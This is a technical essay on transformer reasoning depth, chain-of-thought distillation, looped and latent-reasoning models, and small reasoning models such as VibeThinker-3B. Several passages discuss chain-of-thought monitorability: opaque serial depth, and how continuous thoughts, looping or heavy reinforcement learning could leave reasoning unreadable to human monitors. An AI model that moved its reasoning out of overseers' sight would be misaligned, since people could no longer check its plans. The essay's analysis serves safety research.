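H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that use information from earlier tokens), d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the prompt length. For a 7B Qwen model with 28 layers, the left side of the condition is 57,344, so the shortest prompt that satisfies it has 57,344 to the power of 2¹¹² tokens, or about 10^(10^34.4). For a 32B model with 64 layers, the shortest prompt has about 10^(10^77.8) tokens.

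The numbers are so large because each extra layer multiplies the exponent by 16. Even for a single layer of the 7B model's width, the bound wouldn't apply until the prompt had about 10⁷⁶ tokens. The theorem therefore can't explain why any existing model fails on an actual prompt. Consecutive steps do seem to matter at ordinary prompt lengths, although this doesn't follow from the proof. Kurtulush found experimentally that the 7B model solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps and 23% when it couldn't.

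### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare the depth of real models, because a layer contains many operations and designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind count elementary steps instead in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their motivation is safety, since people can monitor a model's long reasoning by reading it if the model has to write it down.

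The circuits can use two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger. The other applies a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function with at most polynomially many gates in the number of parameters. The limit on gates excludes giant lookup tables, which could store the answer to every possible input in a shallow circuit.

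The user of the method then marks some points in the computation as interpretable, normally the tokens the model reads and writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between these points. For an ordinary transformer, it is the depth of one forward pass.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- **First hidden layer, 2 steps:** each unit multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces a negative result with zero.
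- **Second hidden layer, 4 steps:** each unit multiplies four values by weights at the same time, adds the products in two rounds, and replaces a negative result with zero.
- **Output, 3 steps:** one round of multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The total is 9, although the network performs 24 multiplications.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is not feasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of one circuit that implements the network, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. They did this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, using the longest input each model accepts.

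| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the layers attend to at most 512 tokens, and each contributes 169 steps. Attention takes 71 of these, the feed-forward part 28, and adding results to the running total 2. The other 68 are normalisation, which only rescales numbers to keep them in a convenient range. The four layers that can attend to the whole text contribute 181 steps each. Looking up the input token takes 19 steps and producing the output takes 29, so the sum is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 19 + 29 = 4,490.

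The 27B model has 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Extra width adds few steps because a sum over twice as many numbers needs one more round of addition. DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion parameters has 61 layers, one fewer than Gemma 3 27B.

The 1B model can make up the difference by writing three tokens. This takes three forward passes in a row, with a combined bound of 3 × 4,490 = 13,470 steps, which is more than the 11,662 steps of a single pass of the 27B model. The 1B model's opaque depth is still 4,490, because a person can read the tokens in between.

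A 1B model with three tokens may still be unable to do everything the 27B model does in one pass, because an upper bound limits what a network could compute and doesn't measure what it actually computes. Many of the steps it counts, such as those in normalisation, do no reasoning. The bound also depends on how carefully someone simplifies the circuit. An automatic calculator by the same researchers gives 5,728 for the same 1B model, 28% more than the figure they worked out by hand. Little information also gets from the top layer back to the bottom between passes. One token from Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits, while each layer of the 1B model passes 1,152 numbers per position to the next.

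Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models have less depth than dense ones. Their calculator gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so much of the difference may come from the number of layers rather than the experts.

Other designs could add depth without producing readable text. In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds the output of its last layer back to its first without choosing a token. If people can't interpret these outputs, 1,000 such steps would give the 1B model an opaque depth bound of about 4.5 million. This design would carry more information between passes, but it would remove the readable steps that safety researchers rely on. Deciding what counts as interpretable also takes judgement, and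 Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that much heavier reinforcement learning could make ordinary written reasoning harder to read.

### What depth means for a small student

Distillation can't teach a student to do a task in one forward pass if the shallowest circuit for the task is deeper than that pass, however good the teacher or large the training set. AlphaGo Zero's network must choose a move in one pass when it plays without search. The final model in Christiano's loop must also answer in one pass if it has to replace millions of calls without writing any intermediate steps. This doesn't show that depth limits either model, because there may be a shallow circuit for choosing good moves or answers that no one has found.

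A student that can write out intermediate steps can choose how many consecutive steps to take. Having fewer layers than its teacher therefore does not limit that number, provided it has the few layers needed to carry out one step at a time, but it may have to write more. A teacher's layers can perform a calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, so that its solution gives the result in a single token. A shallower student may be unable to do this, but it could still learn to write the calculation out.

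The extra tokens require more computation, but limited depth alone is unlikely to cancel out a small model's advantage in computation per token. Suppose a task takes 100,000 consecutive steps and, unrealistically, that both Gemma models could use every step of their depth. The 27B model would need 9 passes and the 1B model 23. At the standard estimate of two operations per parameter per pass, that is 486 billion operations for the large model and 46 billion for the small one. The small model would lose its advantage only if it wrote 27 times as many tokens as the large model. Small models sometimes do use more computation in total, as Qwen3.5-9B did compared with Alibaba's 397B model, but long detours and repeated checks could explain that as easily as a shortage of layers.

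### What a network can express and what it can learn

These proofs use hand-chosen parameters, so they show that a suitable network exists, but training may never find it. Merrill and Sabharwal tested how much this matters by training transformers to track shuffles of five objects. Each model saw 100 million sequences and had to give the current arrangement after every shuffle. For each combination of depth and width, they took the best of several runs and recorded the longest sequence on which it was at least 95% accurate.

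With the width fixed at 512, the results followed

layers ≈ 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

so about five more layers doubled the length a model could handle. The theoretical construction needs four. According to this formula, six layers cope with about 23 shuffles and 24 layers with about 310. When the researchers kept the depth at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of hundreds of trillions to reach 310. For this task, what the models learned was close to what the theory says they can express.

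That agreement may not extend to harder tasks. In the chess experiments of Ruoss and colleagues, networks with 32 layers did slightly worse than those with 16. A deeper network can express at least as much as a shallower one of the same width, but these deeper networks were narrower to keep the parameter count equal. Either the lost width or the difficulty of training could explain the result.

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of written steps by training transformers on modular addition, combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. Addition was easy without written steps. On the other three tasks, models that answered at once needed many layers or failed completely, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded unless they had very few layers.

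In those experiments, the researchers already knew the right steps and could generate as many examples as they wanted. Nobody has a general method for finding the steps that solve an olympiad problem or fix a software bug. The student must learn them from its teacher's solutions or its own successful attempts, and each step must be reliable enough that a long chain of them still reaches the right answer. Circuit theory allows for such reasoning in a shallow student, but it doesn't show that a small number of parameters can hold the knowledge needed to choose the steps.

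## Training a model to skip its written reasoning

A student that writes out its steps runs a forward pass for every token. The most ambitious form of distillation would produce a student that gives a reasoning model's answers without the reasoning. Researchers have tried shortening the chain of thought, removing it so the answer directly follows the question, and replacing it with internal calculations that are never written out. A shortened chain still gives the model extra consecutive steps of computation, as do internal calculations if they run the layers more often. Removing the chain leaves only the passes the model uses to read the question and write the answer.

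### Removing the steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model trained to write out its working (CoT stands for chain of thought), then deleted the working from its training texts a little at a time. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. The working takes six tokens. In the next stage the first of these is missing from the training texts, and the model learns to carry on without it. After six stages, nothing is left between the question and the answer. At every stage, training reduces

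loss = −log p(remaining steps, answer | question)

The training is delicate. It worked when the researchers deleted eight tokens per pass through the data, but not 16. Each deletion made the loss jump, so they reset the optimiser, the software that adjusts the parameters, and sometimes deleted extra tokens early to smooth the change. Even then, one of two runs differing only in random seed failed. Deleting from the end of the working did much worse than deleting from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread early steps over all the positions of the question but has only a few positions left for late steps.

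GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, learned this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. When it trained only on questions and answers, it got 29% of four-digit problems right and none of the nine-digit ones. The written steps for a nine-digit problem take 246 tokens, and skipping them made the model 11 times faster. With 11-digit numbers, the model couldn't learn to skip every step, but a version that still wrote some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing them all.

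Multiplication suits this method because it has a shallow solution, even though people do it as a series of steps on paper. A circuit can compute all the digit products at once, then add them in a fixed number of layers, however many there are. Models didn't learn a shallow solution from ordinary training, but they did when the written steps were gradually removed during training. Written reasoning can therefore help a model learn a task even if the finished model doesn't need to write it out.

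Training models to skip their written reasoning was harder on word problems. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose written working had a median length of only about 20 tokens.

| Model | Writes its steps | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
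| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

Phi-3 was the best of the four models at written reasoning but gained only three points from the gradual method, so a model's skill at writing out steps doesn't predict how well it learns to skip them.

### Training on final answers alone

A simpler method is to run a slow procedure and train the model only on its final answers. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, using Llama-2-70B-chat and no human labels. They ran each procedure more than once and mostly kept answers that matched across runs.

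| Task | Slow procedure | Direct answer before | Slow procedure's score | Direct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Track a coin through several flips | Rephrase the question first | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer trivia despite a misleading opinion | Rewrite the question without the opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
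| Pick the better of two replies, as people would | Judge several criteria separately | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K | Chain of thought | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the judging task, the trained model wrote four tokens, while the slow procedure used about 2,100. The trained model could outperform its teacher because the filter removed many of the teacher's mistakes. Without the filter, the score on the letter task fell from 98.0% to 87.5%.

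GSM8K was the one complete failure. The training set had only 7,461 answers, and about 43% of them were wrong, which would hold back any student. With Deng and colleagues' 378,000 examples, Mistral 7B, a tenth the size of Yu and colleagues' model, reached 38% from answers alone. Scarce data therefore probably explains much of the failure. But even with plenty of data and gradual removal of the written steps, Mistral scored 17 points lower than it did when it wrote them out.

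### Masked distillation

In *masked* distillation, the student never sees part of the teacher's reasoning. Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati used Qwen3-4B to teach a 0.5B model this way in *Masked Distillation* (ICML 2026). They gave the student 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's reasoning and trained it to produce the solution. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

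Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, then applied the idea to two copies of the same model:

1. The teacher copy, with its reasoning mode on, solves each training problem. The researchers discard the wrong solutions.
2. The student copy, with its reasoning mode off, sees only the problem and writes an attempt.
3. The teacher sees the problem and the first part of its own reasoning, for example 70% of it, and scores every token of the student's attempt.
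4. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two, as in other on-policy distillation.

A teacher given 70% of the reasoning would write only the rest, so the student learns to begin partway through. A teacher given all of it would go straight to the solution, and the student learns to do the same. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, with the average token count in brackets. In the first two rows, the model trained on GSM8K. In the others, it trained on graph colouring, where it must give each of ten points a colour so that no two linked points match. The training graphs needed three or four colours.

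| Test | Reasoning off, before training | Reasoning on | Trained, 70% masked | Trained, all masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1 (258) | 94.2 (2,332) | 92.9 (1,124) | 91.4 (302) |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 (5,552) | 61.1 (18,190) | 44.4 (13,146) | 17.8 (1,609) |
| Graphs needing 3 or 4 colours | 29.2 (1,576) | 91.9 (6,185) | 97.5 (3,274) | 11.5 (67) |
| Graphs needing 6 colours | 13.7 (1,254) | 45.4 (15,489) | 79.5 (6,906) | 10.5 (66) |

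On GSM8K, the fully masked model came within three points of the reasoning model while using 300 tokens, an eighth as many. That is enough for a worked solution to a school problem, so the model was still using a chain of thought, though a much shorter one. In graph colouring, the solution is just a list of ten colours, which leaves no room for working, and the model did worse than before training.

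This collapse doesn't mean that the network is too small or too shallow for the task. Kalwar and colleagues also trained the same 4B model by supervised fine-tuning on graphs and colour lists alone, and it coloured 88.7% of new graphs of the familiar kind correctly in 68 tokens. That run had 30,000 training steps and the masked method had 200, so comparing their scores isn't a fair test of the methods. The fine-tuned model got only 11.4% on the six-colour graphs and nothing right on GSM8K, where it wrote until it ran out of tokens. Even a bare list of colours gives the model some consecutive steps, because each colour can depend on those already written.

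Partial masking gave the best results on graphs. On the six-colour graphs, it beat the reasoning model by 34 points with fewer than half the tokens. A control run where the teacher saw none of the reasoning scored only 46.7, so masking caused most of that gain. On GSM8K, the same control cut the output to 1,061 tokens and scored 93.5%, so the student learned to be brief without any masking.

The starting model may matter too. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that reasoning models can condense their own reasoning and solve hard problems with little more compute than answering directly takes, while ordinary language models' performance collapses when they must rely on their own reasoning. That would fit the contrast on GSM8K between Qwen3 and the older Llama-2.

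### Do failures follow the number of steps?

If a shortage of consecutive steps causes these failures, direct answers should get worse as problems need more steps, while written reasoning should hold up. Kurtulush tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. He sorted existing problems by a rough count of steps, using calculator operations for GSM8K and equations for MATH. He limited direct answers to 32 or 64 tokens and written reasoning to 2,048. The table shows the results for the 32B model.

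| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written | MATH, direct | MATH, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

The theory of depth suggests this pattern, though its theorems don't apply to prompts this short. Written accuracy hardly falls on problems with more steps, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the fall in direct accuracy. The models didn't just remember the answers either. When Kurtulush used versions of GSM8K with new names and numbers, direct accuracy fell by 9.5 points for the 32B model and 3.9 points for the 7B model, and barely changed for Llama. The large gap between direct and written accuracy remained for all three.

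A fixed chance of error at each step would also make accuracy fall. Based on the model's 53.8% accuracy at two or three steps, a fixed error rate predicts roughly 30% at four to six, but the model got 18.0%. The faster drop hints at a limit on how many steps the model can do in one pass. However, the shape of the curve is uncertain because the one-step group has only 48 problems and the longest group has 14, of which the model answered one correctly. Written reasoning also uses more computation in total, and the study can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the extra consecutive steps.

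Writing out reasoning steps added at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice benchmarks that mostly test knowledge. The models may have seen some of those questions in training. On short programming tasks, writing out steps raised the 32B model's score by 23.2 points but lowered the 7B model's by 28.7. Kurtulush does not explain the drop.

Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from a university-run mathematics competition. This raised the student's accuracy from 64.7% to 69.4%, compared with 91.4% for R1. They then measured the effect of limiting the length of the student's answers.

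| Limit in tokens | Average words | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 69.4% |
| 400 | 120 | 61.9% |
| 320 | 97 | 60.6% |
| 180 | 56 | 51.1% |
| 135 | 42 | 43.4% |
| 100 | 31 | 41.9% |

Accuracy fell most in the speed round, whose problems require several numerical steps. It dropped from 57.4% at 400 tokens to 22.9% at 100, while accuracy in the other two rounds fell by 15 and 19 percentage points.

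These figures probably exaggerate how much the reasoning matters. The average length falls almost exactly in proportion to the limit, which suggests that the software cut most answers off at the limit. If so, some of the points were lost because solutions were cut off before they were finished. The researchers changed the limit only after training, so a student trained to write 31 words might do better. The scores also include problems from the years used for training, and the unlimited run covered about 50 more problems than the others.

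### Looped networks

Looped networks repeat the same block of layers before producing a token, which adds consecutive computation steps without adding parameters or text. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, the Ouro models, which have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters respectively on most benchmarks.

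Ouro can also stop looping early. After each loop, a small extra layer, the exit gate, gives a probability of stopping there. If it gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the total chance of having stopped rises from 0.3 to 0.65 and then 0.86. With a threshold of 0.8, the model would stop after the third loop. Training would otherwise push the gate towards using every loop, so Zhu and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards a spread of stopping points.

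In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so looping didn't help models store more facts. It did help them combine facts, for instance to answer a question that needs two facts in turn. The versions of Ouro with competitive scores on hard mathematics also had further training on written reasoning, so those scores don't show that loops can replace a chain of thought.

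The saving is in memory, not computation. Four loops through 2.6 billion parameters cost about as much per token as one pass through 10.4 billion, which is more than the 8B models that Ouro matches. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared looped and ordinary models of equal total depth and found that

effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × looped parameters

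where r is the number of loops. Four loops therefore make a block worth about 1.9 separate blocks, at the cost of four. Their 410M model with four loops predicted text as well as an ordinary 580M model but cost as much to train as a 1B one. This is a less flattering result than Ouro's, perhaps because predicting text depends heavily on stored facts. Ouro's rivals also came from other developers, who trained them on different data.

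Developers can convert an existing model into a looped one instead of training one from scratch. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes splitting a 1B model into an input part, a repeated core and an output part, then training it further with a randomly chosen number of loops at each step. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists several other conversions and many attempts to make looping more stable. Adding loops after training is still unreliable, and *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives Ouro as a clear example.

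### Continuous thoughts

In a continuous chain of thought, the model still reasons step by step, but it feeds its last layer's output back in as the next input instead of writing words. In a method called Coconut, the model takes a set number of these "continuous thoughts", then returns to ordinary text to write its answer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a vector can in principle hold several candidate next steps at once, whereas a token commits the model to one. This should help with search, and *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites results in which continuous thoughts beat written reasoning on tasks that involve backtracking or exploring many branches.

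The methods differ mainly in how they teach the model to use these vectors. Coconut replaces written steps with vectors in stages and, according to *SIM-CoT* (2025), checks only the final answer. CODI distils the written reasoning as a whole. SIM-CoT trains each vector separately by having a second model reconstruct the matching written step from it. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes models that refine a whole set of vectors together instead of producing them one by one. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that training remains fragile and cites a looped model that took as much computation to train as an ordinary model ten times larger.

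Both designs leave people with less reasoning to read. Running four loops, for example, roughly quadruples the computation between readable tokens. SIM-CoT's second model is a partial remedy. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that researchers can keep it after training and use it to translate the vectors. But its translations resemble the written steps it trained on, and a model might use its vectors for something else. Zhu and colleagues argue that looping makes a model safer, because Ouro gave fewer harmful answers with more loops and its internal steps agreed better with its final outputs, but neither finding would let a person notice a bad plan before the model acts on it.

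### Which tasks fit into one pass

Models have learned to answer directly most successfully on tasks that need few sequential steps. Some of these tasks mainly require recognition, such as judging which of two replies is better or, for the chess network without search, how good a move is. Others repeat a familiar pattern, like colouring small graphs of one type, or can be computed in parallel, like multiplication. Written steps or search helped produce the training data for these tasks, but the finished model mostly didn't need them.

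Training models to skip their written reasoning has not worked for contest mathematics, longer word problems or unfamiliar search problems. Each step depends on the one before, and the right sequence changes from problem to problem, so the model can't learn one shortcut for all of them. These failures don't rule out a shortcut, since the same 4B network coloured either 11.5% or 88.7% of the graphs depending on how it was trained. For developers who want cheaper answers, shortening the chain is safer than removing it. On the 2025 AIME, masking 30% of the reasoning cut the output by a fifth and the score from 61.1 to 54.4, while masking all of it cut the score to 17.8.

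## How few parameters advanced reasoning needs

A model with few layers can still take many consecutive reasoning steps by writing them out. But it has to choose useful steps, and what it has learned about choosing them must fit in its parameters. The minimum number of parameters for this could mean the size of the smallest network that could do it with the right parameter values, the smallest that developers know how to train, or the smallest that costs less than a large model when the cost of every token is included.

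If a 3B model succeeds at a task, the first two minimums for that task are at most 3 billion parameters. A failure is much weaker evidence that the task needs more, because another model of the same size may succeed. SmolLM3, a 3B reasoning model from 2025, scores 41.0 on the 2026 AIME, while VibeThinker-3B scores 94.3.

### Counting bits for facts

The amount of factual information a model must store sets a minimum on its size. A memory of b bits has at most 2ᵇ states, so a network whose parameters take up b bits can store at most b bits of facts, however it is trained. With 16-bit parameters, the limit is 16 bits per parameter.

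Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how close real networks come to it. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Then they trained networks on nothing but short biographies of these people. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, each person's facts take

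log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits

Because the choices are random, no network can compress them. Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, 3 billion parameters hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is enough for the five facts about almost 130 million of these people.

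Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. The looped Ouro networks also stored about 2 bits per parameter, and Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate of 3.6 bits, which would let a 3B model store 1.35 gigabytes. Models trained on ordinary data probably store less. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Labelling the useful text limited the drop to a factor of two.

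Li tested real models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as when a little-known museum opened. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points per month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved as fast as performance on general benchmarks, it would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

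### Why reasoning has no such count

Random facts don't help predict one another, so storing each new fact takes more bits. A short procedure, however, can answer any number of questions. A table of the products of all pairs of nine-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ entries, but the rules of long multiplication fit on a page.

If time doesn't matter, a program of a few kilobytes can find a proof of any provable theorem. It goes through every possible sequence of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a proof. For most interesting theorems, this would take far longer than the age of the universe. A good mathematician is faster because they know which steps are worth trying. Nobody knows how far that knowledge can be compressed. It may consist of a few general habits, or of many thousands of separate tricks that take up space just as facts do.

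A proof that advanced reasoning needs some minimum number of parameters would have to rule out every small program that searches well, and mathematicians have no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Experiments can only lower the known upper limit on that minimum.

### How VibeThinker-3B learned to reason

VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released in June 2026, is the strongest such experiment so far. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open model from Alibaba. As Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, they did not change its design, so the improvement came from further training.

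The first stage was off-policy distillation. Xu and colleagues took problems with known answers or reliable tests, rewrote them into many new ones, and had strong teacher models solve each new problem several times. They treated the teachers' most common answer as correct. They kept several different solutions per problem and discarded wrong ones, along with any text that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks. The student trained on the whole set five times, then twice more on a harder subset, which contained solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that an earlier 1.5B model had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

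Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model on mathematics, code and science, in that order. The method resembles GRPO but gives most weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. They had trained their 1.5B model with a low limit on answer length and raised the limit in steps. The same schedule damaged the 3B model's long solutions, and the model never fully recovered, so they allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

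A further round of mathematics training gave correct solutions a higher reward if they were shorter. If one correct attempt takes 10,000 tokens and another takes 20,000, the first earns 1.2 points and the second 0.8. Wrong answers still earn nothing, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

Training a model on one subject can weaken its performance in another, so Xu and colleagues added a self-distillation stage. They collected correct solutions from the models they had saved after the mathematics, code and science stages, and fine-tuned a single student on all of them. They preferred solutions to which the student gave a fairly low probability, since it had most to learn from those. A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions about format and content. Raschka notes that they did not test every stage separately, so we don't know how much each one contributed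 to the result.

### What it scored

The table compares VibeThinker-3B with a slightly larger model from Alibaba and two much larger ones. HMMT is a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. OJBench has programming-contest problems, and all four models score much lower on it than on LiveCodeBench.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Gemini 3 Pro |
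|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

On the first four tests, the 3B model comes within two points of a model with more than 200 times as many parameters. The larger models' scores come from their developers' reports and public leaderboards, where settings differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

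Xu and colleagues also tested the model on eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Of its 128 submissions, 123 passed all the hidden tests, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2, 124 for Gemini 3 Flash and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. The submissions were four attempts at each of 32 problems, not attempts at 128 different problems, as The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports. With so few problems, the test can't reliably rank models that are a few submissions apart. It is also too easy to separate the best models, since GPT-5.3-Codex passed on all 128 submissions.

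The model probably did not achieve these results by memorising answers. A filter for shared word sequences can miss reworded problems, but The Decoder reports that the LeetCode contests took place after training had ended. The model also did slightly better on the 2026 AIME than on the 2025 one, where it scored 91.4. If it had relied on leaked answers, it should have done better on the older exam. It may still have trained on many problems of the same kinds.

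### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning on checkable problems needs few parameters because it relies on a small set of reusable skills, such as searching, testing conditions, correcting errors and combining steps. Knowledge, in their view, needs many parameters because it covers a vast number of separate facts. They call this the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis.

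The claim about knowledge has good support, though GPQA-Diamond is not the best evidence for it. On that test, Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by six points and beats OpenAI's 20B open model, which scores 71.5. Microsoft's 14B Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scores 81.9, about the same as a 235B Qwen model. Some of VibeThinker's shortfall on science questions therefore probably comes from its training rather than its size. Size matters a great deal on Li's obscure questions, which leave much less room for reasoning.

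The claim about reasoning is harder to establish. The contest scores show that 3 billion parameters are enough for most AIME problems, but they don't show that the network contains a general reasoning core separate from its knowledge. The OJBench results also fit the hypothesis poorly, since VibeThinker-3B trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 10 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 20 even though a program can check the answers.

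A general core should also help outside the subject where the model learned to reason. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a 235B Qwen model answer the same 300,000 mathematics prompts once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They trained one set of students on the answers with reasoning and another on the answers without. The table gives average scores on open-ended tasks. The general tasks were reading comprehension, conversation and following instructions.

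| Student | Mathematics, plain answers | Mathematics, with reasoning | General, plain answers | General, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.5 | 9.2 | 31.8 | 8.2 |
| 3B | 45.5 | 57.5 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
| 7B | 59.6 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 60.4 |
| 14B | 66.3 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 69.2 |

Learning to reason about mathematics made the 3B student 12 points better at mathematics and 11 points worse at general tasks. At 14B, the decline on general tasks almost disappeared. But when Boizard and colleagues used 1.3 million general prompts instead, reasoning raised the 3B student's general score from 52.2 to 64.7. VibeThinker-3B, which was trained on a mixture of subjects, follows explicit instructions about as well as DeepSeek V3.2. So a 3B model can be good at both mathematics and general tasks, but training on mathematical reasoning alone didn't make it good at both.

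Unfamiliar tasks would be a stricter test. In the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a model has to work out a rule from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it has to adapt to new interactive environments. ARC Prize's *Results* for autumn 2026 include no score for VibeThinker-3B, but they show that a model can do well on one format and badly on another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which uses more parameters for each token than VibeThinker has in total, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% and 97.7%. These models also differ in how much practice they had at acting in an environment, so size may not be the cause. Raschka notes that VibeThinker's developers did not train it to use tools or to work as a programming agent.

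### What the best scores cost

VibeThinker's highest scores come from extra sampling. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out five important claims from each solution, and judges whether each claim is true. A solution's weight is the share of its claims judged true, raised to the fifth power. The weight is 1 if all five claims are judged true, 0.33 if four are, and 0.08 if three are. The software then chooses the answer whose solutions have the highest total weight.

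This raised the score on IMO-AnswerBench from 76.4 to 80.6, a gain of about 17 problems, but raised the score on the 2026 AIME by less than one problem.

The extra sampling also cancels out the compute saved by using a small model. The table compares solutions of 40,000 tokens, a length at which attention roughly doubles the compute VibeThinker needs. DeepSeek V3.2 has 37 billion active parameters.

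| Method | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B, one solution, parameters only | 240 |
| VibeThinker-3B, one solution, with attention | 480 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, one solution, parameters only | 2,960 |
| VibeThinker-3B, 32 solutions, with attention | 15,400 |

The last figure leaves out the computation needed to check the 160 claims. Counting DeepSeek's attention would raise its figure somewhat, but 32 solutions from the small model would still take several times as much computation as one from the large model. VibeThinker-3B therefore overtakes DeepSeek V3.2 on IMO-AnswerBench only by using more computation. It still needs far less memory. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, while DeepSeek's model needs 671 gigabytes even at 8 bits.

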